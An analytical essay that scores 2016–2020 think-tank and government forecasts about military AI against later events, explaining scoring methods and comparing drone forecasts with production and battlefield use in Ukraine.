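# How 2016–2020 policy forecasts about military AI have held up

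## The forecasts and the people who made them

Military artificial intelligence is the use, in war or in preparing for it, of computer programs for tasks that once needed a person's perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph, steering a drone around an obstacle or proposing a target. Between 2016 and 2020, think tanks, academics and government advisers, most of them American or European, published many forecasts of how such programs would affect warfare. Some also considered their effect on nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Many looked ahead to 2030 or 2040. Several wars have been fought since then and AI has advanced a great deal, so a reader in December 2026 can check a good part of what they wrote.

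### Why so many appeared after 2015

Armed forces have paid for some AI research since it began in the 1950s. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project of the late 1980s whose designers hoped to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. AI at that time rarely worked well outside the laboratory.

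Deep neural networks improved greatly in the 2010s. These programs have many layers of simple units and learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2012 one won the leading annual photo-labelling contest by a wide margin, and by 2015 the best scored about as well as a person. Armies took an interest because their drones and satellites already collected more pictures than analysts could look at. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Many specialists had expected this to take another decade.

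In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset strategy, a plan to offset the growing conventional strength of China and Russia with new technology, especially autonomous machines. (The first two offsets, against the Soviet Union, were nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s.) Announcements from China and Russia added to the urgency. On 20 July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and less than two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led the field would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) opens with these two events and the US defence strategy of January 2018. It also reports that only a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact. That is weak evidence that few experts were sceptical,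 because people who expect little from a technology seldom write long reports about it.

### Who wrote them, and how

The earliest of the main reports came from the Pentagon's advisers. In November 2014 the department's head of acquisition ordered a study of autonomy from the Defense Science Board (2016), an advisory committee independent of the military chain of command. Its members heard briefings on Pentagon programmes, commercial products and foreign work. They stopped gathering information in August 2015, seven months before AlphaGo's match and ten before they published. Their task was to identify obstacles to greater use of autonomy, which largely took for granted that greater use was valuable. They concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" and that the Pentagon must move faster. Their forecast is a table, without years, that sorts capabilities into those already available,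 those likely in the near term and those that may come in the long term. Object recognition is in the first group, natural language processing in the second, and judgement and intuition in the third.

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, published it in July 2017. They drew lessons from how governments had handled four earlier technologies that changed war (nuclear weapons, aircraft and spaceflight, cyber operations, and biotechnology) and applied them to AI, whose future progress they expected to matter at least as much. Such analogies can offer some insight into how governments behave, but they are a poor guide to when things will happen.

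Forecasts about China could also draw on what the Chinese military wrote. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used openly available Chinese-language material. The title comes from some Chinese military thinkers' idea that combat will one day move too fast for human minds to follow. Because Kania relied on such writings, much of what she reported is evidence of what Chinese planners intended. She also listed obstacles that could keep them from achieving it, including a shortage of skilled people.

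Geist and Lohn, of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, held three expert workshops in 2017. Sixteen people met in Santa Monica on 1 May, 19 in San Francisco on 25 May and 15 in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. The first group, many of them RAND staff, worked through imagined crises of the coming decades and asked which uses of AI would tempt a nuclear power. The organisers had based that session on the premise that the world's future politics are easier to predict than the development of AI. The second group mixed AI researchers with nuclear specialists, and the third, largely people who worked on policy, had to say what they would do about the problems the second had raised. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely but could not agree on how or why. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers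 who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession, so the view that AI would change little may have had too few defenders. Anything the participants said about software also predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in a paper posted three days after the last workshop.

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, used the most explicit method of the group in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*. He developed it for a book in 2000, which covered 29 categories of military technology, and added ten more categories when he used it again in 2018. For the book, he started with what physics allows, read the research literature to see what laboratories were likely to produce within twenty years, and then asked experts, including some at the nation's weapons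 laboratories, to correct his first estimates. Each category gets one of three ratings. "Moderate" change means an improvement of a few per cent, or at most a couple of tens of per cent, in some measure such as speed or range. "High" means perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" means that forces can do important things on the battlefield that they cannot now attempt. O'Hanlon calls the terms subjective, but they give later readers something to measure against. He also graded his own forecasts from 2000 and found that the hardest thing to foresee was what military organisations would do with a technology once they had it.

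The European reports leaned more on essays and discussion. *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018), from the London think tank Chatham House, has separate chapters on war, human security and the economy, and looks 10 to 15 years ahead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran the longest project, a two-year study of AI and nuclear risk funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation. SIPRI published three volumes of essays, on the Euro-Atlantic region in May 2019, East Asia in October 2019 and South Asia in April 2020. For the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (June 2020), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues collected material on the AI plans of every nuclear-armed state except Israel and drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. They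 found little official detail on AI in nuclear forces and called what could be said about the overall effect "informed speculation".

Almost all of these authors assumed that AI would improve a good deal but remain limited. Geist and Lohn excluded a stall in progress because they thought it would change little, and a machine far beyond human intelligence because they thought it would change everything. Cummings and colleagues thought a machine with the full range of human abilities might be decades or even centuries away. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) were an exception. Their study from The Hague, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, which had support from the Dutch defence ministry, reported that most experts expected such a machine by the middle of the century, and it told defence planners to allow for it. They complained that most writing on the subject imagined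 today's armed forces doing today's tasks with somewhat better tools.

### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 revision changed only one word of that definition, replacing "human operator" with "operator". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the category includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. Terminal guidance is a different, more limited capability in which a person chooses the target and software steers the weapon over the last stretch.

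"Autonomy" by itself is harder to define. The Defense Science Board reserved the word for systems that can devise and choose between courses of action, and called systems that follow fixed rules automated. By that standard, a ship's gun that fires by fixed rules at any incoming missile is automated, though it also meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A forecast that autonomy will spread can therefore mean different things depending on which definition it uses.

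A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments but leaves the decision to a person. SIPRI (2025) divides the work of these systems into describing a situation, predicting what may happen next and recommending what to do. Even a system that only describes can influence the person in charge, because it shapes how they see the battlefield.

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. The United States, Russia and China put such weapons on submarines and mobile launchers because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy fixed silos. A counterforce attack threatens these weapons because it targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A country that knows its submarines and launchers will survive has no need to fire early in a crisis, but one that fears losing them may decide to use them first,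 even if its rival isn't planning an attack. AI is relevant mainly because it might improve sensors and analysis enough to find the hidden submarines and launchers.

Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have no strong reason to strike first, escalate a crisis or race in arms. Geist and Lohn treat these as three separate kinds of stability, and point out that what helps one can harm another. A promise of massive automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, but it is dangerous in a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders move forces as signals and mistakes are easy. SIPRI uses the term more narrowly, to mean that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. So the claim that AI "undermines strategic stability" may be true in the wider sense if worried states build more missiles, even if none of them has come closer to launching one.

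Wars since 2019 have provided much more evidence about the conventional forecasts than about the nuclear ones. Most of it comes from Libya, the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Gaza since October 2023, and Iran in 2025 and 2026. None of these wars was between two nuclear-armed states, so claims about nuclear crises have to rely on weaker evidence, such as weapons tests, deployments and official doctrine.

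### Predictions, conditional forecasts and scenarios

These reports contain three kinds of statements about the future, which later readers often confuse. A prediction is a claim that something will happen, preferably by a given date. A conditional forecast is a claim only that one thing will follow if another happens. An illustrative scenario is a story about what could happen, written to make planners think.

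Geist and Lohn's report contains scenarios, conditional analysis and a prediction. In one scenario from their first workshop, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to persuade an invading Indian army to withdraw. The participants were not forecasting that this would happen. In the conditional analysis, Geist and Lohn take several possible courses of AI development and consider what each would mean to three camps: "Complacents", who think the dangerous tasks are too hard for AI; "Alarmists", who think AI may manage them but should have no part in nuclear war; and "Subversionists", who expect an enemy to trick it. Their prediction is cautious. They think it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could advise leaders on at least some parts of a decision to escalate.

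Forecasters often made conditional predictions when they were unsure how AI would develop. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that if armies find commercial AI harder to adapt than many expect, existing powers such as China and the United States stand to gain more from moving first. Boulanin and colleagues reasoned similarly that if the stronger of two nuclear rivals uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, it weakens the other's deterrent and reduces stability, whereas the gap may close if the weaker state does so. Neither forecast indicates which condition to expect, and a conditional forecast remains untested if its condition is never met.

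Allen and Chan wrote that their ten military scenarios were "not meant as firm predictions", and Cummings and colleagues disclaimed any attempt at specific predictions about particular technologies. It would be unfair to count a scenario as an error because it did not come true. But both papers also made claims about what would happen. Cummings and colleagues judged that machines acting on their own in the physical world, including weapons, were unlikely to arrive fully in the near term. Allen and Chan, outside their scenarios, wrote that preventing the wider military use of AI was "likely impossible".

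## How a policy forecast can be scored

Even a plain prediction can be hard to mark right or wrong years later. Geist and Lohn's prediction about AI advice on escalation has a date, 2040, which many forecasts lack. But "could advise" might mean only that a suitable program exists, or that a president would consult one. "Reasonable to expect" might mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty. Someone who chooses between these meanings after seeing the outcome will be tempted to pick the ones that make the forecast look right, or the ones that make it look wrong.

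### The scoring rule

For each claim, the scorer copies the exact words and notes when the report appeared, the year by which the claim should come true and how confident the forecaster was. The scorer then writes down what would count as success before looking at the evidence. Careful writers of forecasting questions set these terms before anyone makes a forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to forecast, includes instructions that each question must state the exact conditions for judging the outcome, along with a date and a source that will settle it. The policy reports of 2016–2020 seldom specified all of this, so the scorer has to supply the missing conditions from each report's own definitions.

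A claim then gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held up | What the claim describes has happened, within the time limit and on any reasonable reading of the words |
| Held up in part | One part has happened and another has not, or the whole has happened late or on a much smaller scale than the claim implies |
| Failed | The time limit has passed without the event, or something has already happened that contradicts the claim |
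| Not yet due | The time limit lies ahead and the evidence so far does not settle the matter |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readers could look at the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts |

*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that a reader can still judge an imprecise forecast if every reasonable reading of it is true, or every one is false. Loosely worded claims therefore do not always belong in the last row. A claim without a date takes the time horizon of its report, if there is one. By that rule, the undated claims of Cummings and colleagues reach their deadline between 2028 and 2033. It is hard to say when a "near term" entry in the Defense Science Board's table would have failed. A conditional forecast stays "not yet due" until its condition is met.

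Scoring in December 2026 favours forecasts that something will happen over forecasts that it will not. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true early but usually cannot fail before then, while a single counterexample can disprove the opposite forecast at any time, and nothing can confirm it until the deadline passes. Counting only the settled claims would make bold forecasts look better than they are and sceptical ones look worse, so the count has to include the claims that are still open.

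### Capability, use and effect

A forecast about military technology should be scored separately on capability, use in war, and strategic effect, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded a set of forecasts from the 1990s, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. As a claim about capability, that forecast holds up once somebody has built and tested such a swarm. A claim that swarms would be used in war holds up only if an army has fought with one. Thousands of individually piloted drones would not count, because the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another. A claim about strategic effect would be that swarms change who wins battles or make a nuclear rival more likely to strike first.

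Kott and Perconti offer a workable standard for scoring forecasts of capability. They counted a technology as available if it had reached level 8 on the Pentagon's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that the actual system had been built and had passed its tests. They also counted it if it was on sale or in operational use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. They did not require level 9, success in real missions, because whether a war breaks out depends on politics, not engineering.

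A claim about use in war needs a documented case in combat, and a claim about widespread use needs evidence of more than a trial. Claims about effect are the hardest of the three to score because they require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, nobody can observe how the war in Ukraine would have gone without drones.

### Why probability scores rarely apply

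When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time, which is a convenient benchmark. The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

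The trouble is that policy reports mostly use words. Suppose one of them calls a development "likely".

| "Likely" read as | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who wrote "likely" and turned out wrong did slightly worse than the benchmark on the first reading and more than three times as badly on the last. The difference comes entirely from the scorer's guess about what "likely" meant. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters often do not state their confidence, and that those who do tend to use terms like "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities. Allen and Chan's "likely impossible" is even harder to turn into a number.

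Occasionally a forecast comes with enough information to score it. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list, who judged about 45 per cent of it accurate. If Kahn and Wiener's confidence in each item is taken to be 0.9, their average Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent throughout. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he allows that they may have meant something weaker.

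That calculation needs a long list of similar forecasts, and many claims about military AI concern events that may happen once or never. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty with predictions of human-level AI: forecasters may do well on short, well-specified questions and badly on long, fuzzy ones, and there are no resolved cases to check them against. Forecasts about a nuclear crisis involving AI also lack resolved cases. The wording of such forecasts usually allows nothing more precise than a verdict in words, with the reasons given.

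### What earlier scoring studies found

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran the study most directly relevant to military forecasts. They took 81 statements from publications of 1990–2000 that described warfare around 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, the papers of an Army project, O'Hanlon's 2000 book and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

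The average mark was 0.76. If half marks or better counts as a success, 81 per cent of the statements succeeded. By another measure, 89 per cent succeeded because they pointed to a line of research that had since made progress and was still active. That measure is very forgiving, since a forecast of a weapon that engineers have improved for 25 years and still cannot field would pass. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which the same two men wrote for the NATO Defense College, repeats the average as "76% or better".

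They also found that forecasts about acquiring and processing information did better than forecasts about physical effects. The 38 statements on sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. With half marks as the threshold for success, 36 of the 38 succeeded, against 30 of the 43. If the two kinds were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). With a stricter threshold, above half marks, the gap narrows to 32 of 38 against 27 of 43, and the result is weaker (P = 0.035). Albright had found a similar pattern in the 1967 list, where about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that trends in computing power and cost were already steady enough in 1967 to extrapolate.

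This result does not show whether sensor-driven forecasts did better than software-driven ones, because the better-scoring group includes both. Within that group, sensing averaged 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81. These averages slightly favour sensors, but the appendix lists only 14 statements under sensing and 16 under command and control, so two or three failures account for the gap. The categories also don't cleanly separate sensors from software. A sensor that recognises targets with its own onboard computer appears under sensing, although the hard part is the software, and a gun that finds its target and fires automatically appears under weapons.

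The 0.76 score covers only forecasts about capability. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear weapons, strategic questions and forecasts about how armies would fight, which are the subjects that matter most in policy reports. They also dropped vague statements and changed "possible, if research goes well" to "will be available". All the graders worked for the Army, which funds the long-term research that such forecasts are supposed to guide. None of this makes the figure wrong, but it is no reason to expect three-quarters of the claims about AI and deterrence to come true. Evidence on political forecasts is less encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' predictions for many years, wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance five years out, although Open Philanthropy examined the scores and found a smaller decline than it had assumed.

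Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule and got much lower scores. Their study, done for the Pentagon's research office, covered about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of those looking further ahead did. The rule explains part of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. If a forecaster in 1996 predicted a machine for 2020 and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

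Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. This is reassuring for the 2016–2020 reports, since most relied on expert judgement and were vague about dates. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

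The finding about horizons may not extend to the longest forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts, all of ten years or more, from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and technology. Forecasts of more than twenty years did no worse than forecasts of ten. But Mullins could verify only 435 of the 769, and Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of a date.

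Of the forecasters from 2016–2020, only O'Hanlon had published a comparable set of forecasts that was already old enough to grade. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, he returned in 2018 to the 29 technologies in his 2000 book. He had predicted revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in nineteen. He gave himself an A-minus. The book's main argument, that most military technology would improve gradually, had held up well, as had both of the revolutionary ratings.

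His own table supports a harsher reading. He changed all eight "high" ratings, moving robotics up to revolutionary and the other seven down to moderate. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. That leaves 19 of the 29 original ratings unchanged. Rating every technology "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings but missed computers, the most important change on the list, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how useful a forecast was. The comparison does show why a grade means little without a simple baseline, which the policy reports on AI rarely offer.

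O'Hanlon learned most from two mistakes. He had underrated robotics because he looked at technologies one at a time and did not foresee the effect of putting small, cheap computers into aircraft and many other machines. The wars after the attacks of September 2001 then gave the US military urgent reasons to arm drones. He had also correctly expected much better computers, but he missed a large part of their effect because he did not foresee how vulnerable they would leave the weapons that depended on them. By early 2017 the Defense Science Board was reporting that virtually no major American weapon system had computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for.

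### Where the scoring itself can go wrong

Anyone who sets the conditions for a forecast's success in December 2026 already knows roughly what happened in Ukraine, so it helps to have a written record from before the event. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, wrote that the US Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat Systems, a programme of light, networked vehicles, was decades away. That was easy to write after the programme had been cancelled. But O'Hanlon deserves credit for foresight, because he doubted in print at the time that light vehicles could replace heavy tanks, and explained that he saw nothing in the trends in engines and armour to make it possible.

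The choice of claims can decide the result before scoring starts. Open Philanthropy complains that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prophecies that came true, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. A fair sample includes dull claims as well as quotable ones, but it still misses what a report left out. Kott and Perconti admit that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, though they regard failing to predict a technology as just as serious as making a false prediction. O'Hanlon's failure over cyber vulnerability, for example, would not appear in a list of his claims.

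When a forecast is worded vaguely, its score depends partly on the scorer's opinion. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they would have to be. Mullins applied a fixed dictionary of meanings to such words and rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed on a five-point scale. Fye and colleagues report that government documents need more interpretation than other sources, though their forecasts succeed about as often. For the claims about military AI, it is safest to show each claim's wording alongside the interpretation used to score it, so that anyone who prefers a different interpretation can change the verdict.

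Policy forecasts can also alter what they predict. Kahn and Wiener hoped that studies like theirs would lead governments to change course, though they thought the link from prediction to policy to new prediction was very tenuous. The Defense Science Board forecast that autonomy would spread and also urged the Pentagon to expand its use. A warning can prevent the danger it predicts if governments heed it. A forecast that something will happen should still be scored as false if it does not happen. But an unfulfilled warning is poor evidence of bad reasoning if governments acted on it, and showing that they did takes more than showing that they acted after it was published.

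Much of the evidence from recent wars comes from people with something to gain. Armies exaggerate their successes, and manufacturers want to be able to say that their weapons have worked in combat. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* also lists programme managers who misrepresent their projects to get resources as one reason for excessive hopes in the US military. Kott and Perconti's graders sometimes knew that public sources made a technology look more or less advanced than it was, but had to rely on those sources anyway. A manufacturer's hit rate for its own drone is therefore only weak support for a verdict. Wreckage that outsiders have examined is better evidence, and so is an admission of failure by the side that built the weapon.

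## Cheap drones in large numbers

Recent wars offer more evidence about cheap drones than about anything else in these forecasts, though much of it comes from the Ukrainian government. The reports often combined three claims, any one of which could come true without the other two: that drones would become cheap and numerous, that they would coordinate as swarms, and that they would make tanks, warships and crewed aircraft obsolete.

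In 2017, when a good small drone cost about $1,000, Allen and Chan thought the price might one day fall to $50. They argued that an air force could have a million drones for the price of one advanced aircraft, and that large, expensive platforms might become obsolete. They also expected weak states and terrorist groups to acquire precision strike, the ability to hit a chosen object from a distance, which had mostly belonged to rich armed forces.

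Hammes (2016) made a fuller case in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*. He had served 30 years in the US Marine Corps and worked at the National Defense University. He expected 3D printers to make drone bodies cheaply, and fast enough for a small factory with 100 printers to produce 10,000 drones a day. Onboard software would let each drone navigate without satellite signals and recognise its target, so an enemy could not jam it and an army would not need a pilot for every one. A small drone carries little explosive, but it can hit a fuel truck, an ammunition dump or a parked aircraft, which then supplies most of the explosion. Hammes called this "bringing the detonator". He concluded that numbers would matter again, after decades in which the United States had relied on a few precise weapons. He also thought that drones might favour defenders so heavily that armies would end up in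 trenches, as in the First World War.

Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, limited the chapter to technologies that would affect military capabilities between 2020 and 2025, and wrote that drones and missiles "are rendering manned aircraft obsolete". O'Hanlon (2018) made the narrower claim that within 20 years many countries would be able to attack parked aircraft with swarms of small drones. He reasoned that even a small charge in the right place can disable a wing or an engine.

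### Output and price

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and its government planned 7 million for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Most of the recent growth is in FPV drones, small attack drones that a person flies through an onboard camera. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that 3 million of these were delivered in 2025, almost two and a half times the number in 2024. By July 2026, President Zelensky was claiming production of 10 million drones of all kinds a year and a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives a late-November estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026.

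Ukraine's General Staff, quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026), expects more than 7 million Russian FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before.

| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Ukraine, FPV drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million | no figure |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 3 million | about 4 million |
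| 2026 | 7 million planned; 10 million a year claimed in July | 8–9 million | over 7 million planned |

These figures are rough. TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments that Russia makes only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, and puts Ukraine's likely total for 2026 at 5 or 6 million. The trend is better supported than the exact totals. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, estimated the same 2.2 million for 2024 and expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 per cent.

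The claim that drones would become numerous has held up, even on the lowest estimates. Hammes's figure of 10,000 a day was close to Ukraine's output in 2025, about 11,000 a day, but Ukraine needed far more than one small factory to reach it. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts over 160 companies making FPV drones. Hammes also expected industrial mobilisation to become possible again, because a factory that prints commercial goods can switch to weapons by changing its software. Ukraine did mobilise its industry. But according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press quotes, the United States made only about 100,000 combat drones a year, despite the Pentagon's Replicator programme to buy drones by the thousand.

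Prices are harder to establish. Robotics Press' *Ukraine's Million-Unit FPV Production Capacity Signals Shift to Disposable Drone Warfare Economics* gives $500 to $1,500 for an FPV drone, citing only "industry estimates". OSW's figures for 2025 allow a rough check. The original state budget for domestically made drones was about $18.5 billion and the expected output was 4.5 million, or about $4,100 per drone. That average includes long-range drones and heavy bombers, so FPV drones must cost much less.

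To reach Allen and Chan's $50, the price of a drone would have to fall twentyfold from $1,000, which means halving about 4.3 times. To get there by 2026, it would have had to halve about every two years. If the price is now $500, the bottom of the estimated range, it has halved once in nine years and at that rate would reach $50 around 2056. If it is now $1,500, it has risen. The following comparison with an advanced aircraft assumes an F-35 fighter at about $90 million, the price implied by Hammes, who described a $2 million drone as costing one forty-fifth as much.

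| Price of one drone | Drones for one F-35 | Cost of a million drones |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (possible future price, 2017) | 1,800,000 | $50 million |
| $500 (low estimate, 2026) | 180,000 | $500 million |
| $1,000 (actual price, 2017) | 90,000 | $1 billion |
| $1,500 (high estimate, 2026) | 60,000 | $1.5 billion |

A million drones would cost the same as one F-35 only if each cost $90. A stealth bomber costs several times as much as a fighter, so using one for the comparison would allow a higher price per drone. Allen and Chan wrote only that the price *might* fall to $50 one day, which is too vague to score, but prices have not followed the path they suggested.

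Similar money also buys a more capable drone now. In 2018 O'Hanlon wrote that quadcopters with a range of about a kilometre cost hundreds of dollars. An FPV drone costs about that much or somewhat more, but it flies several times as far and carries an explosive charge, so much of the progress has been in performance rather than price. Hammes's example was more accurate. He described a drone that University of Virginia researchers had 3D-printed in a day and guided with an Android phone, and he gave its cost as $2,500 in 2016 and $800 in 2020.

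The claim about weak states and armed groups has also held up, although it partly described what was already happening. According to Hammes, the Islamic State carried out over 80 drone attacks between October 2016 and January 2017, killing about a dozen soldiers and injuring 50. Allen and Chan published six months later. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles since November 2023, and in July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, more than 1,500 kilometres away. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Iran helped all these later attackers, so their attacks are weaker evidence of what a group could do alone. Hammes also expected insurgents and terrorists to strike at intercontinental range, but none has done so with a drone.

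### Why people still fly most of them

An FPV attack usually starts with a reconnaissance drone, which watches the front and streams video to a command post, where someone picks out a target, such as a parked truck. The FPV crew, working from a dugout or cellar a few kilometres back, fits an explosive charge to its own drone and launches it. The pilot flies it wearing video goggles while colleagues watch the reconnaissance video and give directions. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries its video back. In the last seconds the pilot steers for a weak spot, such as an open hatch, and the charge explodes on impact.

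FPV drones are demanding to fight with. Watling (2025) explains why in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which draws on visits to Ukrainian units for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Pilots need a connection with almost no delay and have to stay still while flying, which makes them targets. As each side got better at hunting the other's pilots, crews moved back and lost range. Most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions. Crews can also see far more targets than they can hit.

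Software that took over the flying would relieve much of this. It was central to Hammes's forecast, in which drones could become numerous because they would need no pilots. In Ukraine, drones became numerous with a person still flying nearly every FPV drone. Terminal guidance exists, but a Ukrainian drone officer told Watling that his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it hits much less often than a pilot does, except against a few kinds of target. Hammes correctly predicted large numbers of drones, but cheap cameras, motors and radios, along with a large effort to train pilots, made them possible without the software he expected.

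### Jamming, cables, nets and interceptors

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so the pilot loses the video feed or control of the drone. Watling found that jamming can keep radio-controlled FPV drones out of part of the battlefield. It also interferes with the jamming side's own drones and radios, so units have to coordinate it, sometimes down to the level of a single platoon. Hammes foresaw jamming in 2016 and expected it to be defeated by drones that could operate without a radio signal.

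A simpler answer to jamming spread in Ukraine, the fibre-optic drone. It carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it, and both the video and the commands travel along the fibre, where a jammer cannot reach them. The reel adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the enemy can still find and attack the pilots. Neither Hammes nor O'Hanlon suggested such a drone, though armies had steered anti-tank missiles by wire for decades and Hammes's paper mentions such missiles as an expensive alternative to drones.

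These forecasts also give little attention to physical barriers. Hammes expected troops to dig in and bases to need stronger protection, but his 2020 list of counter-drone methods includes only shooting drones down, lasers, electromagnetic pulses, hacking and jamming. In Ukraine, gun crews surround their dug-in howitzers with mesh screens and open the screens only to fire. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank platoon commander says his T-72 now stays hidden under webbing. According to Watling, a suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable.

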